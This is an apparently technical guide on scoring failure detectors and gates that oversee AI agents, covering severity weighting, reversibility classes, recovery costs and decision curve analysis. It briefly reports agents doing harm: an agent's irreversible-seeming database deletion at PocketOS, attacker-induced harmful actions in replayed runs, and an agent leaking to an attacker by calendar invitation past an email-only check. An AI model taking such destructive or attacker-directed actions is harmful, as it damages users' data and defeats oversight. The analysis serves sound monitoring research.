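Comparing a detector's plain miss rate with its weighted miss rate, the share of harm it misses, is a quick way to check whether it tends to miss the more harmful failures. The weighted rate is higher when the missed failures are more harmful than average. Detector A has a plain rate of 0.10 and a weighted rate of 0.43, while detector B has 0.25 and 0.06. The gap equals the covariance between harm and being missed, divided by the average harm, so it is zero when a detector's misses are unrelated to severity. This check doesn't require deciding how much weight to give a false alarm.

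*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which answers to send to a reviewer who can check only 20% of them. It uses 720 answers from a question-answering benchmark, half of them wrong. One method sent the answers most likely to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by the severity of the error and by how easily the reviewer could correct it. The first method left 60.5% of the wrong answers unchecked and the second left 60.0%. When the wrong answers were weighted by severity, however, the unchecked share was 12 percentage points higher for the second method, even though its formula included severity. It often passed over the most severe errors because they were hard to correct.

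A small gap is harder to interpret, because the weights limit how large it can be. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared weighted and plain error rates for a system that answers questions about British building rules, using severity weights from 1 to 3. The average gap was 0.005, and 87 of the 95 confidence intervals included zero. But with those weights and 150 questions, the weighted rate could be at most 1.17 times the plain one, even if every error were on a top-category question. In the running example, which uses weights of 1, 10 and 100, the limit is 12.9 times, and A's weighted rate is 4.3 times its plain one.

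### A threshold for each action

Severity also changes when a detector should flag an action. As before, flagging is worthwhile when passing the action has at least as high an expected cost as flagging it. For an action that has probability *p* of being a failure and would then do net harm *h*, this means

*p* × *h* ≥ (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a false alarm has a weight of 1, this is the same as *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *h*). The threshold is 1/2 for an action that could do only minor harm, 1/11 (about 9%) for one that could do serious harm and 1/101 (about 1%) for one that could do irreversible harm. At a 2% chance of failure, an agent should pause before deleting what may be the only copy of a database, but not before moving a file to another folder. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) credits this method of giving each case its own threshold to Zadrozny and Elkan (2001).

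A single threshold based on the average harm of 7.75 would be 1/8.75, or about 11%. At that threshold, a detector would pass an action with a 5% chance of irreversible harm, even though passing it has an expected cost of 5 and flagging it only 0.95. It would also flag an action with a 20% chance of minor harm, even though flagging it has an expected cost of 0.8 and passing it only 0.2.

Usually nobody knows in advance how bad a failure would be. In that case *h* becomes the expected harm if the action fails. Consider two actions that each have a 5% chance of failing:

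- The first has a 4.9% chance of a minor failure and a 0.1% chance of an irreversible one. Passing it has an expected cost of 0.049 + 0.1 = 0.149.
- The second has a 4% chance of a minor failure and a 1% chance of an irreversible one. Passing it has an expected cost of 0.04 + 1 = 1.04.

Flagging either action has an expected cost of 0.95, so the right decision is to pass the first and flag the second. A detector that reports only the chance of failure gives both actions the same score, so it will get one of them wrong. A good detector therefore has to predict severity as well as the chance of failure.

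Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated the difference this makes for agents that use software tools. Each of 20 runs contained 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Three gates could use the same checks, namely automatic verification, a trial in a sandbox and human approval, and had the same computing budget. They differed in how they chose which actions to check:

| The gate ranks actions by | Tasks with a severe side effect | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
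|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Severity | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × severity | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking by severity alone prevented the most severe side effects, but ranking by the product led to the least harm overall. Part of the product gate's advantage over the first gate comes from human labour that the computing budget doesn't include, since it sent nearly twice as many actions to a person. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how well each check works and how accurate the forecasts are, so it supports the logic of the rule more than the size of the benefit.

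The result depends heavily on those forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate rule that picks the cheapest adequate check for each action. With its normal forecasts, 7% of tasks had a severe side effect. Halving its severity estimates raised this to 18.8%, slightly worse than halving its probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues propose estimating severity by giving each tool a fixed value, based on facts such as whether it can change data and how sensitive the data are. This value is then multiplied by a factor for the size of the action, such as the number of records or the amount of money. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) instead uses probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity before the model acts and predict whether its next tool call will carry low, medium or high risk. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the probe was right on 90.3% of 987 calls.

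That figure has the same weakness as plain accuracy in failure detection. Because 876 of the calls were low-risk, labelling every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe correctly labelled 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, but it labelled 17 of the other 20 as low-risk. With the thresholds above, the detector would have flagged each of those 17 only if its chance of failure reached 50%, rather than 1%.

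According to Park and colleagues, multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm only if the probabilities are calibrated, the severity numbers are true quantities and not just ranks, and the losses can be added together.

### More flags or better ranking?

Ferzana's robot study shows how easily a severity-weighted score can improve without the detector getting better at telling failures from harmless cases. A simulated robot crosses a 20-metre-wide arena with eight obstacles. A classifier uses one second of sensor and motion data to predict whether something will go wrong in the next five seconds. The severity weights are 1 for straying more than three metres off course, 5 for passing within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 for a collision.

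Over 2,000 simulated episodes, Ferzana compared standard training, which corrects only for the rarity of failures, with training in which each example has a weight of 1 + 2*c*, where *c* is its cost. The results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four classifiers, were:

| | Standard training | Severity-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity recall | 0.851 | 0.985 |
| Severity-weighted recall | 0.860 | 0.977 |
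| False-alarm rate | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.934 |

The weighted version missed a tenth as many severe cases but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The other three classifiers had little room to improve, because their high-severity recall was already above 0.99. The robot never hit anything in these episodes, so all the severe cases were near misses.

Ferzana then tried an adaptive version, which gives more weight to failures that happen at high speed, close to obstacles or with unreliable sensors. Its high-severity recall was 0.998, but its false-alarm rate was 0.499. When Ferzana set the thresholds so that both weighted versions had a false-alarm rate of about 0.333, high-severity recall was 0.986 for the adaptive version and 0.984 for the fixed one. Ferzana acknowledges that almost all of the apparent improvement came from flagging more often.

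There is no matched comparison between severity-weighted and standard training. The slight fall in AUROC does not suggest that weighting improved the overall ranking, although the ranking of severe cases alone may have improved.

Ferzana's "missed cost" also leaves out the cost of false alarms, and including it can change whether severity-weighted training is worthwhile. On an average test fold, the weighting cut the missed cost by 1,627, from 1,940 to 313, but added about 1,140 false alarms. It was therefore worthwhile if a false alarm cost less than 1.4 times as much as straying off course. However, the test data contained every failure but only about one in nine of the normal cases. In the original proportions, the weighting would have added about 10,300 false alarms, and it would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about a sixth as much as straying off course.

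In a second simulation with a less cautious robot, 108 of 600 episodes ended in a collision. The adaptive version caught 98.4% of the cases that led to a collision, compared with 85% for standard training, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless cases.

Severity-weighted recall can therefore rise just because a detector flags more, and flagging everything always brings it to 1. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code, notes that such a system can likewise raise its plain recall to any level by blocking more. The study reports its own auditor's 30% recall only alongside the auditor's 16% false-alarm rate. To compare detectors fairly on weighted recall, we need either equal false-alarm rates or a cost for false alarms that lets us combine the two rates into an expected cost.

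### From levels to numbers

The weights of 1, 10 and 100 are an assumption. Evaluators usually start with levels such as "minor" and "serious", which rank failures but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The severity scale for agents' actions in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) is ordinal in this sense. Weights of 1, 3 and 9 would fit the three levels of the running example equally well, and would again give A the lower total, at 570 units against 1,040.

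Numbering the severity levels 1, 2 and 3 is still a choice of weights. It makes one failure at the top level count as much as three at the bottom, but few people would accept that losing a database is only as bad as misfiling three documents.

Some kinds of harm have a natural scale, such as the amount stolen in payment fraud. For self-driving cars, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses accident statistics to estimate how likely a collision would be to kill a pedestrian, given the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. It converts this estimate into a severity between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by how urgently the car needs to detect the pedestrian. The score also counts the worst object in a scene 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so that many good detections can't hide one dangerous error. That aim may be sensible, but the multipliers come from the researchers' judgement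 rather than the accident data, and the result is no longer a share of expected harm.

Assigning a failure to a severity level is also hard. A second, blind rating of He's building-rule questions agreed with the first on 91 of 150 questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.226, not far above chance. Agreement was better in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), in which several readers judged how badly errors in scanned text distorted its meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 depending on the language and the task. The average of the readers' ratings was more reliable than individual ratings, which is a reason to use several raters.

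A single rating can decide the comparison between A and B. B is ahead by 83 units, and rating a failure as serious instead of irreversible lowers its harm by 90. If a second rater made that change to one of the six irreversible failures that A missed, A's cost would fall to 1,068 and A would be ahead.

The choice of weights can determine which detector ranks first, so someone who has seen the results can pick weights that favour a particular detector. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore requires evaluators to fix the weights before they see any test results. This prevents such manipulation, but the weights may still be wrong.

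### A few failures carry the score

Heavy weights also make a score less precise, because a few failures determine most of it. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

*balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey data, explains the effective sample size as the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For the 200 failures, it is 1,550²/104,150, or about 23. A weight of 1,000 for irreversible failures would reduce it to 11, barely more than the number of irreversible failures.

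With 23 effective cases, A's severity-weighted recall of 0.57 has a margin of error of about 0.20. With 200 equally weighted failures, the margin would be about 0.07. These margins are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, which isn't true of either detector.

B's score is even less certain than its bootstrap confidence interval suggests. The bootstrap, a common way to get such an interval, draws many new samples from the observed cases and recalculates the score each time. B caught all ten irreversible failures, so no new sample can contain an irreversible miss, and the interval runs only from about 0.89 to 0.97. One such miss would lower B's score to 0.87, below that interval. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different statistical setting. When a few weights were very large,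 the bootstrap sometimes underestimated the uncertainty when the error was large, and a procedure designed to fail 10% of the time failed 13% to 18% of the time.

Lonkar likewise shows that risk can remain even when a test finds no errors. A detector that misses one irreversible failure in ten has a 35% chance of catching all of the next ten. Even a detector that misses 26% would catch all ten one time in twenty. If B had missed just one irreversible failure, its cost would have been 1,175, more than A's 1,158.

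Adding more minor failures to the test would hardly help, because they carry so little of the weight. A more useful approach is to test the detectors on extra irreversible failures, staged in a safe copy of the system, and reduce the weight of each so that together they still count as ten irreversible failures. With 100 irreversible failures at a weight of 10 each, the total harm is still 1,550, but the effective sample size rises from 23 to 170. The staged failures have to resemble real ones, or the score will be a precise measure of how well the detectors catch staged failures rather than real ones.

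## How should a score count harm that cannot be undone?

The choice between the two detectors depends on the weight of 100 for an irreversible failure. Detector A's penalty is 558 units plus six times that weight, because it misses six irreversible failures, while detector B's penalty is 1,075 units whatever the weight. B therefore has the lower penalty only if an irreversible failure counts for more than about 86 false alarms. Unlike "minor" and "serious", which describe how bad a failure is, "irreversible" describes whether anyone can repair it.

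### Severity, reversibility and scope

Severity is how much damage an action does if nobody repairs it. Reversibility is whether someone can repair the damage, and how much work or money that takes. Scope is who or what the damage reaches. An action can be high on one and low on another. Permanently deleting a scratch file is irreversible but does little damage. A day-long outage is expensive even though service can be restored. An email that sends a salary list to the whole company has a wide scope, and people who read it will still know the salaries after the message is deleted.

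A detector that reports only the chance of failure leaves out all three. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two runs that are equally likely to fail. In one, the agent may open the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and in the other, it may email the wrong person, which may not be easy to reverse.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by what it would take to recover from them:

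| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent restores the earlier state itself | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action, such as a refund, gets close enough at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

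R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can restore that state without help, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The class depends on the surroundings as well as the command. At PocketOS, a deletion through Railway's dashboard would have taken effect only after 48 hours, so it might have counted as R1. The agent's actual deletion was R3 because only Railway could recover the data, though for some days it looked like R4.

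The classes leave out severity, and Waghmare and Sufi say the classes are not a substitute for it. An R2 action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real tools that agents can call. They rated 333 as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as irreversible (R4), which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft ones, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change.

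They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where different rules would have paused the model. In 29 runs, they could identify the harmful action an attacker had induced.

| Rule for pausing | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every action that writes data | 18 | 1,895 |
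| Reversibility classes, with extra checks on web access | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility classes, with web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

All 11 extra catches depend on treating a web request as a way for data to leak. Without that assumption, the classes did no better than pausing before every write. The harmful actions were attacks rather than mispredictions, so the replay is weak evidence about how well the classes would work in a failure detector.

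### Grading the worst action

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* puts reversibility and scope on one ordinal scale, from L0 to L6. An episode with no harmful effect is L0, and a blocked attempt is L1. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it isn't. An action that reaches another person or shared data is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5. An episode takes the level of its worst action, but two or more harmful actions of rising severity make it L6.

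The order of the checks is a value judgement. It ranks new access above wider reach, and wider reach above irreversibility, so adding an outsider to a calendar event (L4) counts as worse than deleting the user's only copy of a thesis (L3). The scale also ignores the size of the loss. Deleting a shopping list and deleting the thesis are both L3, and so is deleting fifty theses, because only the worst action counts.

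The scale exposed a gap in an existing benchmark. A defense that removed dangerous tools seemed to cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 defended episodes, the agent reached the attacker by calendar invitation, and the benchmark checked only for emails. Three language models that graded the same records agreed closely with the rule-based grades (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91), although they graded all three L6 episodes as L4.

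### Probability, severity and reach

For a score, quantities are more useful than ranks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much an action can affect, such as the number of customer records it can reach. Severity is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − recoverability). Recoverability is the chance that someone notices the damage in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of corrupting 100 records, with 1 unit of harm per record. If someone would notice in time 90% of the time and could then repair the damage 80% of the time, recoverability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.28 × 100 = 0.56 units.

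Multiplying the averages of the factors underestimates expected harm when the factors rise together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where an attack worsens all three factors at once, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Mispredictions can have the same effect. An agent that mistakes production for staging is more likely to act, and damage in production spreads further and is harder to repair.

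Nagaraj and Lee also argue that review cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Suppose a firm requires that the average loss in its worst 1% of sessions stay below $2,500. In their example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of sessions. Catastrophes alone then bring the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to almost $30,000. The firm can't meet its limit by reducing other losses, so it has to make the catastrophic action impossible, for example by withholding the permission that action needs.

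The proof assumes that review and rollback have no effect on catastrophic actions, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. This is reasonable for a monitor like Dubey's, which scores steps the agent has already taken, but not for a detector that pauses an action before it runs. If such a detector caught catastrophes regardless of their size, the average loss would fall in proportion to the share it caught. The simulated average loss was about $148,000, so the detector would have to catch at least 98.3% of catastrophes, and reviewers would have to stop every one it flagged. The dollar amounts are illustrative, so this is only a rough indication of how good a detector must be to replace a missing safeguard.

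### Expected recovery cost

Reversibility can enter a score by replacing the full damage with the expected cost of recovering from it. If a repair works with probability *r* and costs *c*, and the damage is *D* when the repair fails, then

expected recovery cost = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *D*

If a deletion would do 200 units of damage, and a backup has a 95% chance of reducing that to 5 units, the expected damage is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 14.75 units. Without the backup, it is 200. If a false alarm does 1 unit of damage, an agent should pause before the deletion when the chance of failure is at least 6.3% with the backup, or 0.5% without it.

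This can change which detector is better. Suppose the company in the running example made similar backups of the files involved in its ten irreversible failures. Each of those failures would then count for 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 instead of 100. A's total would fall from 1,158 to 616.5 while B's stayed at 1,075, so A would become the better detector even though neither had changed.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the backup is. About two-thirds of the 14.75 comes from the one time in twenty that the restore fails, and if the backup worked only 80% of the time, the cost would be 44. The Swedish producers who lost their finished edit had a backup system, but it had failed. Someone must also notice the deletion before the backup expires. If the chance of that were only 80%, the chance of recovery would fall from 95% to 76% and the cost would be 51.8.

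A repair can do damage of its own. When Waghmare and Sufi restored an old copy of a file that a colleague had edited since the agent's mistake, the restore erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Merging the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict for a person to resolve when they were on the same line. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor. Because results vary between systems, estimates of *r* should come from trying the repair in the system where the agent works.

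People also disagree about what a good recovery is. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two recovery plans. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15). Overall, participants preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. A recovery cost of 5 units can therefore depend on an unstated choice about what counts as recovered.

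*Revisable by Design* (2026) studies agents whose instructions change partway through a task, making some completed steps wrong. Undoing a step costs nothing if it had no effect, usually little if it has an exact inverse, and more if the agent has to compensate for it. Some steps can't be undone or compensated for. A better model or prompt can't reduce these costs, but adding an undo function or moving the irreversible steps to the end can.

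### The value of waiting

Economists give another reason to treat irreversible harm differently. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry each studied choices such as whether to develop a natural area. Clearing a forest can't be undone, so if people might learn more about its value by waiting, keeping the choice open has value of its own. Economists call this quasi-option value.

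Suppose an agent's action would gain 10 units but has a 20% chance of destroying something worth 40. A check would use up 1 unit and reveal whether the action would destroy it.

| | Harmless (80%) | Destructive (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Check first, then act only if harmless | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Act now, when the action is reversible | 10 | −5 | 7 |

Acting now has a positive expected value, but checking first is worth 5 more. In the last row, the agent can undo the action for 5 units but loses the gain by doing so. Acting now is then worth the same as checking first.

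OECD's *Quasi-option value* says the argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If the reviewer couldn't tell a destructive action from a harmless one, the check would just waste 1 unit. The argument doesn't require risk aversion, because the rule still compares expected values. In Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), people behaved largely as the theory predicts, and chose less irreversible options when they expected to learn more.

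*Metis AI* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents and argues that ordinary expected-value reasoning gives too little weight to keeping options open, because it treats a decision as a single calculation. That criticism is fair when the choice is between acting now and never acting. But a failure detector is used to choose between acting now and pausing to check, so the expected cost of its errors already includes the value of waiting.

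In the table, failing to flag a destructive action costs 29 units more than flagging it (−30 instead of −1), and flagging a harmless action costs 1 unit. At a 20% chance of destruction, flagging therefore saves 0.2 × 29 − 0.8 × 1 = 5 units, which is the whole value of waiting. If the action is reversible, the net cost of a miss is only 4, so the threshold probability is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, and flagging and not flagging tie. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes one form of the extra charge on irreversible choices as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the choice if possible. Here that loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and subtracting the 1-unit cost of the check again leaves 5.

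An evaluator should add option value only when the harm figure leaves it out. Suppose a company has the archive of an old project, and reviving the project has an even chance of earning 60 or losing 40, for an average gain of 10. If the company can wait to learn which outcome it would get, it will revive the project only if it would earn 60, so the archive is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30. An agent that deletes the archive therefore destroys 30 units of value, and a harm figure of 10 would leave out 20 units of option value.

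This correction may be small in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

### A larger weight

An evaluator can account for all this in a score by giving irreversible failures a larger weight. The weight should come from the expected recovery cost, including any lost options. Multiplying that weight because the harm is irreversible counts irreversibility twice. If the weight of 100 already assumes that recovery is impossible, doubling it raises A's cost from 1,158 to 1,758 and widens B's lead from 83 units to 683 without any new information. The same mistake can happen with scope if the harm figure already covers every affected customer and someone multiplies it by the number of customers.

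Raising the weight without limit creates a different problem, because flagging every action eventually beats any detector that can miss an irreversible failure. Flagging all 10,000 actions incurs a penalty of 9,800 units, so it beats A once an irreversible failure counts for more than about 1,540. B missed none of these failures in the test, but if its true miss rate for them is 1%, it would miss 0.1 on average in 10,000 actions, and flagging everything would be better at any weight above about 87,000.

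Someone who sees only a weighted total also can't tell which kinds of failure produced it. A's six irreversible misses add 600 units, the same as 600 misfiled documents would.

### A veto

A score can include a veto, which sets it to zero after a sufficiently grave miss. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2020) uses one for self-driving cars. Its metric multiplies detection quality by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

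In one example, a car's cameras and software detect five of the nine objects in a street scene and raise no false alarms. Recall is 5/9, or 56%, and precision is 100%. The safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car might kill, which a reader couldn't tell from precision and recall alone.

The milder factors count some harm twice, because a missed object lowers both the detection quality and the collision factor. When the factor is zero, the double counting no longer matters, but the score loses almost all its information. With a veto on irreversible misses, detector A would score zero, the same as a detector that missed all ten or a policy of never flagging anything.

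A veto acts like an infinite weight, so it also ends up favoring the policy that flags everything. This happens sooner with larger tests, because a good detector is more likely to miss at least one irreversible failure and score zero. A detector that misses 1% of irreversible failures has a 90% chance of catching all of them when the test contains 10, but only a 37% chance with 100 and less than 1% with 500.

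*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to actions instead of scores. Its guard rates the reversibility of each planned sequence of tool calls from 0 to 1, using the rating of the least reversible step, and refuses any sequence rated below 0.8. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, the guard improved average task success in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Success rose by 11 to 18 percentage points for four models on airline tasks, but it fell from 46% to 21% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B on retail tasks. Task success doesn't measure the harm the guard prevented, so the refusals may still have been worthwhile. But a rule based only on reversibility will refuse an irreversible action even when it is almost certainly what the customer wants.

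### A separate limit

The remaining option is to report irreversible misses separately and set a limit on them:

| | A | B | Flag all | Flag none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, irreversible failures at 100 | 1,158 | 1,075 | 9,800 | 1,550 |
| Expected cost, irreversible failures at 10,000 | 60,558 | 1,075 | 9,800 | 100,550 |
| Severity-weighted recall, with a veto | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
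| Expected cost without irreversible failures | 558 | 1,075 | 9,800 | 550 |
| Irreversible failures missed, of 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only the last two rows, which count each failure once, show that flagging nothing has a cost of 550 units on the recoverable failures alone, slightly less than A's and about half of B's. At these weights, the only reason to use either detector is to stop irreversible failures.

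*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) helps explain when irreversible harm should have a separate figure. Calling a loss irreversible may mean that it closes off options, which a price can reflect. It may also mean that the loss differs in kind from what would be gained, as with the extinction of a species. That difference is a reason not to give the loss an ordinary weight. Sunstein adds that what is lost is not therefore infinitely valuable, which is a reason not to treat the loss as a veto either.

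Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars and that choosing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They prefer a hard limit because, under any finite penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the harm.

But their own limit allows an irreversible catastrophe in one session out of 1,000, and someone had to decide that one was acceptable and two were not. A limit therefore also implies a trade-off between irreversible failures and other costs, although nobody has to state it. If a company rejects A for missing irreversible failures and chooses B, it accepts 517 more units of other costs to avoid six such misses, or about 86 units each. Publishing that figure next to the limit would let readers judge whether they would make the same trade.

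Testing a limit on the miss rate also requires far more irreversible failures than the ten here. A detector would have to catch 299 in a row before we could conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

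## What does decision curve analysis show about a detector?

Whether detector B is better than detector A depends on how many false alarms people would accept to catch one irreversible failure, and they will disagree about that number. Decision curve analysis, a method from medicine, calculates a detector's value at every number in a plausible range, so people don't have to agree on one in advance. At each number, it compares the detector with reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

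### A threshold reveals an exchange rate

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the method for models that predict disease. Researchers usually graded such models by accuracy, which leaves out what happens to patients. A full decision analysis includes patient outcomes but often needs extra data on costs and preferences. Vickers and Elkin started instead from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment. They assumed that this threshold reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against a needless treatment.

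Their example was prostate cancer that may have invaded the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands next to the prostate. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, explain that a pathologist can confirm the invasion only after the operation, so the surgeon has to decide beforehand whether to remove the vesicles. Leaving invaded vesicles in place risks a return of the cancer, while removing healthy ones risks long-term incontinence.

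Suppose a patient would want the vesicles removed if the chance of invasion were at least 10%. At exactly 10%, the two choices are equally good for him, so

0.10 × (benefit of a needed removal) = 0.90 × (harm of a needless one)

The benefit is therefore nine times the harm. In general, at a threshold probability *p*ₜ, the harm of a needless treatment is *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) times the benefit of a needed one. This is the rule that the threshold equals 1/(1 + cost ratio), used in reverse, so choosing a threshold also implies a cost ratio.

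Vickers and Elkin applied decision curve analysis to several models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles. They found the range of thresholds in which a model was useful, how much benefit it brought, and which model was best.

### Net benefit

Give each correct flag a value of 1. A false alarm then costs *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ). If a model correctly flags TP people out of N and needlessly flags FP, its average value per person is

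net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

The unit of net benefit is true positives per person, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases in every 100 people with no false alarms.

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, while treating everybody has a net benefit equal to the prevalence minus the healthy share times the odds at the threshold probability. The net benefit of treating everybody falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero when the threshold equals the prevalence. No model can have a net benefit above the prevalence, which is the net benefit of finding every case with no false alarms.

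Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an invented study of 100 men with high levels of prostate-specific antigen, a warning sign of prostate cancer. High-grade cancer is present in 25 of them. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The net benefits are:

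- biopsy for every man: 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 0.167
- biopsy only if the marker is positive: 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 0.164

Using the marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, which makes it slightly worse than biopsying everyone at this exchange rate. At a threshold of 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 0.095 compared with 0.0625 for biopsying everyone.

A decision curve plots these values against the threshold. At each threshold, the policy with the highest line is best. The lines for the marker and for universal biopsy cross at about 11%, so the marker helps only people with a higher threshold.

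Most thresholds on the horizontal axis are irrelevant to any real decision. Vickers and colleagues plot only those from 5% to 20%, because they think no urologist would routinely do a biopsy at a lower risk and hardly any patient would refuse one at a higher risk. In their example, a hypothetical statistical model is best throughout that range, so doctors with different priorities could all agree to use it.

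Choosing a range of thresholds is also a value judgement, although a milder one than choosing a single ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) suggested 10% to 40% for a similar decision about biopsy. Its model predicted any prostate cancer rather than only the high-grade kind, which may explain the higher thresholds. In 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer, the model was better than both default policies at all thresholds from about 10% to about 90%, so the choice of range made no difference.

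### Reviewing every action, or none

For an AI agent, treating everybody means reviewing every action (the flag-all policy), and treating nobody means letting the agent act with full autonomy (the flag-none policy). In the running example, detector A correctly flags 180 of the 10,000 actions and raises 490 false alarms, while B correctly flags 150 and raises 980. At a cost ratio of 50, the net benefit is 0.0180 − 0.0490/50 = 0.0170 for A and 0.0150 − 0.0980/50 = 0.0130 for B.

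| Cost ratio | Threshold probability | A | B | Flag all | Flag none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0180 | 0.0149 | 0.0190 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.0170 | 0.0130 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.0131 | 0.0052 | −0.0780 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.0058 | −0.0095 | −0.2250 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | −0.0065 | −0.0340 | −0.4700 | 0 |

Net benefit ranks policies in the same order as expected cost, because it equals the prevalence minus (expected cost / cost ratio). For A at a ratio of 50, that is 0.02 − 0.149/50 = 0.0170. The decision curve also shows the range of thresholds over which a conclusion holds. A is the best of the four policies at every threshold from 0.2% to 27%, which corresponds to a miss costing between about 2.7 and 465 times as much as a false alarm. A team unsure whether its ratio is 20 or 200 can therefore choose A in either case.

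When the alternative is to review everything, a count of reviews avoided is easier to understand than net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend reporting this count when treating everyone is current practice. It equals the gain in net benefit over flag all, divided by the odds of the threshold. For A at a ratio of 50, it is (0.0170 − 0.0004) × 50 = 0.83. Using A is equivalent to avoiding 83 needless reviews per 100 actions without missing any failures. For B the figure is 63.

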